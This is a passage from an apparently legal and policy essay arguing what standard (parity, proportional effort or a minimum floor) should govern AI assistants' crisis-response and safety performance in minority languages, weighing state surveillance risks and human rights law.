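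But weak commercial safeguards don't reliably protect speakers from state surveillance. The state is developing its own systems, and Lopez and Ottinger found that its progress in minority languages was not reaching the commercial models that people use. The models they tested still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian on request. The state could therefore read speakers' messages while the commercial assistants they use still fail to protect them.

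A company can also improve a crisis response without building a tool for the police. It could run the filter without storing the messages it flags, and refuse to share the filter's training examples. If local law makes that impossible, the company may well conclude from its human rights due diligence that it should not offer the assistant there in that language. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and a developer might still serve them safely if it kept their messages out of reach of the Chinese authorities.

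The risk of surveillance is therefore a good objection to a rule that requires models to understand all languages equally well everywhere, regardless of how governments use that ability, but it doesn't justify a company's weak safeguards in Welsh or Basque.

### The standard with the most legal support

Effort in proportion to risk fits the legal materials best. The first step in discrimination law is to compare results, so a company with recognition rates of 95% in one language and 75% in another has to explain the difference. The difference is allowed if it has an objective and reasonable justification, which depends largely on what the company did with the data and money it had. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should likewise address the most severe harms first and take measures that match their severity, and neither the Principles nor discrimination law sets a score that a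 safeguard must reach.

Parity has much less support as a requirement. Quebec's rule that French software must be "at least equivalent" comes close, but it covers a single language. The Framework Convention sets a standard of full and effective equality, which points towards equal results, but it requires only adequate measures, and only from states. Parity is still the right starting point for the comparison, because the company has to justify any shortfall from it.

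The case for a floor is strongest where a failure can kill. States must protect the right to life, and the test under the EU's product liability rules is whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, regardless of how well it works in another language. Either could support a floor for crisis response, though a regulator would have to set the level. A floor cannot replace equality law, because a company could meet an 80% floor in the minority language while withholding a filter it already had that would reach 95%.

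Disclosure is already part of due diligence under the Guiding Principles, but it does not excuse a company from making improvements it could easily afford.

On this reading, the hypothetical company has to test its crisis response in both languages, publish the results, and give the minority language a share of the budget that reflects the danger to its speakers. The company does not have to reach 95% in the minority language immediately. But if the assistant recognised so few suicidal messages that people would be safer without it, the money spent would be no defence, and the company should stop offering the assistant in that language until it worked better.
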